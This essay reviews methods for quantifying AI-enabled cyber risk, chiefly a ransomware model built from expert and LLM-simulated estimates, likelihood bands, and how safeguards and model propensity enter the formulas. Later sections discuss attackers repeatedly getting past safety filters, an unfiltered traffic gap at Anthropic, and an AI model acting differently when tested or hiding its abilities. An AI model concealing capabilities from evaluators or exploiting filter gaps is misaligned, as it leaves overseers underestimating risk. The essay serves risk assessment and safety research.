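In the most fully documented scenario, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in a web application, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The table gives Murray and colleagues' estimates for a world without useful AI.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Best guess | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
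| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The gang has to get in, run its program, gain administrator rights, explore the network, spread to other machines, gather data, stay in contact with its software, send the data out and encrypt the files. The best guesses for these nine steps give:

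P = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

The expected damage is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The figure of ten gangs comes from another multiplication. The researchers assume that 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks for ransomware services. About 200 of these are ten-person gangs, and 40 per cent of those gangs target companies of this size. Of the gangs that do, 40 per cent both steal and encrypt data, and 29 per cent of that group break in through software flaws. The shares come from different surveys of ransomware in general, so multiplying them means assuming that a gang's choice of victim is unrelated to how it breaks in.

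As a check, the researchers estimated what all ransomware gangs would earn if their members did as well as these. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to one firm's estimate that victims paid $813 million in 2024. This supports the order of magnitude of the model's ransom payments, but those make up only a fifth of its total damage.

In another test, Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer disputed all three. This is evidence that the reviewer read critically, but an expert can recognise a planted error without being able to tell whether the right figure is 0.5 or 0.7.

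### Nine experts and five personas

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The questions used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to find them. The experts imagined an AI model that could solve a given task and everything easier, but usually not anything harder, then estimated each factor for a gang with full access to that model.

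The study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them alone. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of the two rounds.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a probability cannot exceed one, which limits how far apart the estimates can be. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

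Experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average should perhaps have given wider ranges. The correlation between distance and width varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulation still gave all nine experts equal weight, while Cooke's method would have weighted them by their performance on questions with known answers.

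The nine experts assessed only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower.

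Such differences compound because three of the four factors in the formula are quantities. If two of them are 70 per cent lower, the total is 91 per cent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The simulated experts also agreed more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five answers came from one model.

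### A two-hundredfold range

The next table shows the simulated specialists' results for the ransomware scenario.

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark results as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Both benchmarks solved | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is not comparable to the earlier $102 million for gangs without AI. The earlier figure is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the most likely value in a skewed distribution whose average is much higher. In the table, solving both benchmarks roughly doubles the most likely damage. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the first row, where the highest figure is about 200 times the lowest.

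In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the risk. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to make attackers less dangerous. The simulated specialists suggested that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in the specialists' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

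The effect can be large. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest value is 0, the most likely 50 and the highest 400, the mean is 100. If a second assessor agrees on 50 but gives a range from 20 to 80, the mean is 50. The estimated risk halves even though both assessors chose the same most likely value.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can still help compare risks and show their direction. Even the direction is doubtful where it may depend on the shape of a range. The results are also out of date, because the study's best model on Cybench solved only 55 per cent of the tasks and came before Claude Mythos Preview.

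### Bands instead of points

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that exact probabilities give a false impression of precision for events that have never happened. In its method, an assessor places each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The highest likelihood band covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion.

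The method also covers far more than the cyber models do. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they look for harm from competence, such as skilled deception, and from incompetence, such as mistakes. The hydrogen station's faulty forecast would count under this method, although it falls outside Anthropic's definition of misalignment. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that each scenario gets less attention as a result, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

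Assessors who disagree slightly will choose the same band unless an edge falls between their estimates. Estimates of one in 20 and one in 80 share a band, for example, although the closer estimates of one in 9 and one in 11 do not. The bands are also wide, since eight of them cover twelve orders of magnitude and at least some must span more than a factor of ten. But the range in the ransomware model is wider still, so saying the damage is probably between $10 million and $1 billion would leave out little that the model can support.

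The final report card is harder to defend because it gives the highest risk level found and does not add the scenarios together. If a system could cause the same disaster in ten independent ways, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the total probability would be about one in 100. The report card would still give it the same level as a system with only one of the ten. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method also takes the highest well-justified estimate. This is sensible for a warning, but if a regulator compared the result with a limit, the same system would tend to look more dangerous when a larger team assessed it.

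### Where safeguards and propensity belong

Both methods have a place for judgments about safeguards and about a model's behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given capability) × P(harm given misuse)

One example of evidence for a step in a risk model is a test in which attackers got past a safety filter 30 per cent of the time. Before relying on that figure, an assessor would consider how closely the test resembled real use. The assessor would also need to know whether 30 per cent is the success rate per attempt or per attacker. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 97 per cent chance of getting through at least once. In that case, blocking accounts after a few attempts could reduce the risk more than slightly improving the filter.

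The cyber models leave out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full access to the AI, because people can still get around the safeguards on even the most advanced models. They suggest adding a factor later for the probability that an attacker gets access.

That factor should not multiply the whole risk, because gangs without AI still attack companies. If R₀ is the risk without AI, R₁ the risk when every gang has full access, and a the probability of access, a simple version is:

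R = R₀ + a × (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose R₀ is $100 million a year, R₁ is $200 million and a is 0.3. The risk is then $130 million. Multiplying R₁ by 0.3 would give $60 million, which is too low because the gangs would cause $100 million in harm without AI, and a safeguard can remove only the risk that AI adds.

Propensity can enter at two points. If a criminal asks for help, the model's tendency to refuse affects the probability of access. If the model itself might cause harm, there is no criminal to count, and the formula becomes:

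R = opportunities × P(model attempts harm given an opportunity) × P(attempt succeeds) × damage

The second factor is the model's propensity to take a specific action in a specific situation, whereas an alignment score covers the whole model. Because propensity is this specific, testers can in principle estimate it by placing the model in that situation many times. Anthropic's equation has a similar structure but no numbers.

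The estimate fails if the AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Murray and colleagues note that the model could also hide its abilities, or testers could fail to bring them out. Either would make every risk model that relies on the test results too optimistic, and Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other factor in the calculation. Suppose the estimated risk is $100 million if the tests are accurate and $1 billion if they are not. A 10 per cent chance that the tests are wrong raises the expected risk to $190 million, and even a 5 per cent chance raises it to $145 million. An analyst has to apply this doubt to all the scenarios together, because an AI model that conceals its hacking skills on one benchmark can probably conceal them on others.

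### Numbers that can be proved wrong

The best argument for putting numbers on these judgments is that other people can show when the numbers are wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded damage stays flat, someone has to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

The ransomware model shows that readers can find errors in a numerical estimate even before new data arrive, which they could not do if a report only described attacks as "frequent". One of the model's estimates for the number of attempts starts from three or four successful attacks per person per year. The researchers multiply by ten for the members of a gang, divide by a success rate of about 10 per cent, and get about 350 attempts. But some of their evidence counts attacks per affiliate, their term for the whole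 gang. If a gang rather than a person has three or four successes, the estimate falls to about 35 attempts, below the model's 5th percentile. The final figure of 200 relied more on how much work a gang could do, so the error may not affect it fully.

Comparing predictions with recorded damage will be harder. Very few outcomes would contradict a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. Attackers' AI, companies' defences and policing all change at the same time, and the cyber models leave out improvements in defence, so damage could stay flat even if the models were right about how AI helps attackers.

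Murray and colleagues hope to make public predictions about controlled experiments in which some people attempt a hacking task with AI and others without it. These experiments would test single factors much more cleanly. For example, a test of the step in which a gang gains administrator rights would not depend on how many companies report ransomware.

Some judgments still can't sensibly be expressed as numbers. Murray and colleagues consider amateurs who attack the control systems of a uranium plant, which they assume does not happen today. Because the baseline number of attackers is zero, multiplying it by a factor for AI's effect still gives zero. An analyst would have to invent an absolute number of future attackers or add a separate term, as with an accident missing from an event tree. Attacks that nobody has thought of are even harder to quantify. For these, a written description of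 what would have to go wrong is more informative than a probability without evidence.

Wisakanto and colleagues require a written scenario and rationale for every numerical band, so a reader who rejects the number can still use the reasoning.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates of risk. A developer may therefore report a risk as "moderate" or give ranges of probabilities and damages. However, a "moderate" rating cannot be compared with later events unless the developer also defines the term.

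### Safety grades as a management factor

A company's safety grade is another judgment someone might want to add to these formulas, as refineries do with an audit score. Two sets of grades are available for AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling much more capable systems. Anthropic received a C+, the highest overall grade given.

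Stelling and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind the cyber models, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Total scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. Because the scores are based on published documents, a company could raise its score by writing a better framework without changing how it tests or monitors its models.

Converting the scores with API 581's refinery formula shows why a factor for AI companies needs its own calibration. A score of 35 per cent would give a factor of 2, and 8 per cent a factor of about 6.9. Every company would have a factor above 1, because the formula treats 50 per cent as average and no company scored that high. If the base rate came from these same twelve companies, the factors would predict at least twice as many incidents as the companies had.

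Dividing each factor by the average of all the factors would correct the total, but it would not show that the company with the lowest score is three and a half times as dangerous as the one with the highest. Testing that would require comparing the scores with later incidents. With twelve companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and with the eight companies in the index it would have to exceed about 0.71. In other industries, the correlations between safety surveys and accidents are mostly much weaker than that, so even a useful grade would probably not show a statistically significant correlation.

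Neither grading scheme has a scale based on accident counts at companies with each grade. The index averages the opinions of a panel, which makes the result less dependent on any one person, but a C+ could mean that everyone gave a C+ or that an A and a D were averaged. Users would need the individual grades to know how much the factor might change with another panel.

The grades also overlap with the rest of the calculation. A company's filters could count twice, once in the probability that a criminal gets access and once in the grade. The factor should therefore use only the marks for what the risk model leaves out, such as whether staff would report a fault.

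### Eleven months without a filter

A company's grade can miss lapses in its safeguards. Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on some contractors' traffic for eleven months, yet the company had received a C+ in both 2025 editions of the index, the best grade of any company.

The case shows that the filters may not be running even at the best-graded company. A panel that reads policies and asks companies questions could hardly have known about a fault that Anthropic itself did not know about.

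One lapse at a company graded C+ does not show that the grade has no value. A C+ allows for some lapses, and companies with worse grades may have had more or longer ones. Estimating a management factor would require the rate of such lapses at companies with each grade, which a single case cannot provide. The harm this lapse made possible also cannot be determined from its length, because it depends on who the contractors were and what they asked.

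The number of lapses a company discloses is an unreliable measure of its care, because careful companies find a larger share of their lapses. Suppose a careful company has two lapses and a careless one has ten. If the careful company finds and discloses 80 per cent of its lapses and the careless one only 10 per cent, the public record will show an average of 1.6 lapses for the careful company and 1 for the careless one. An analyst who calibrated a factor on that record would give the careful company a worse factor and give every company a reason to stop looking for lapses. To make the counts comparable, outside inspectors would have to search every company equally hard.

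A direct measurement of the filters would be more useful than the grade. Let c be the share of traffic that passes through the filters and f the share of harmful requests that the filters miss. If harmful requests are spread evenly over all traffic, the share that gets through is:

c × f + (1 − c)

Suppose the filters miss 5 per cent of harmful requests and cover 99 per cent of traffic. About 6 per cent of harmful requests then get through, rather than the 5 per cent a test of the filters would suggest. If engineers improve the filters until they miss only 0.5 per cent, about 1.5 per cent still get through, two thirds of them in traffic the filters don't cover. The gap would be less serious if contractors are less likely than the public to make harmful requests, as they may be, but someone who knew about it would send every harmful request through it.

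An auditor can measure c by comparing the total number of exchanges with the number that the filters checked. A company could run the same comparison every day and would notice a filter missing from millions of exchanges long before anyone revised a grade.
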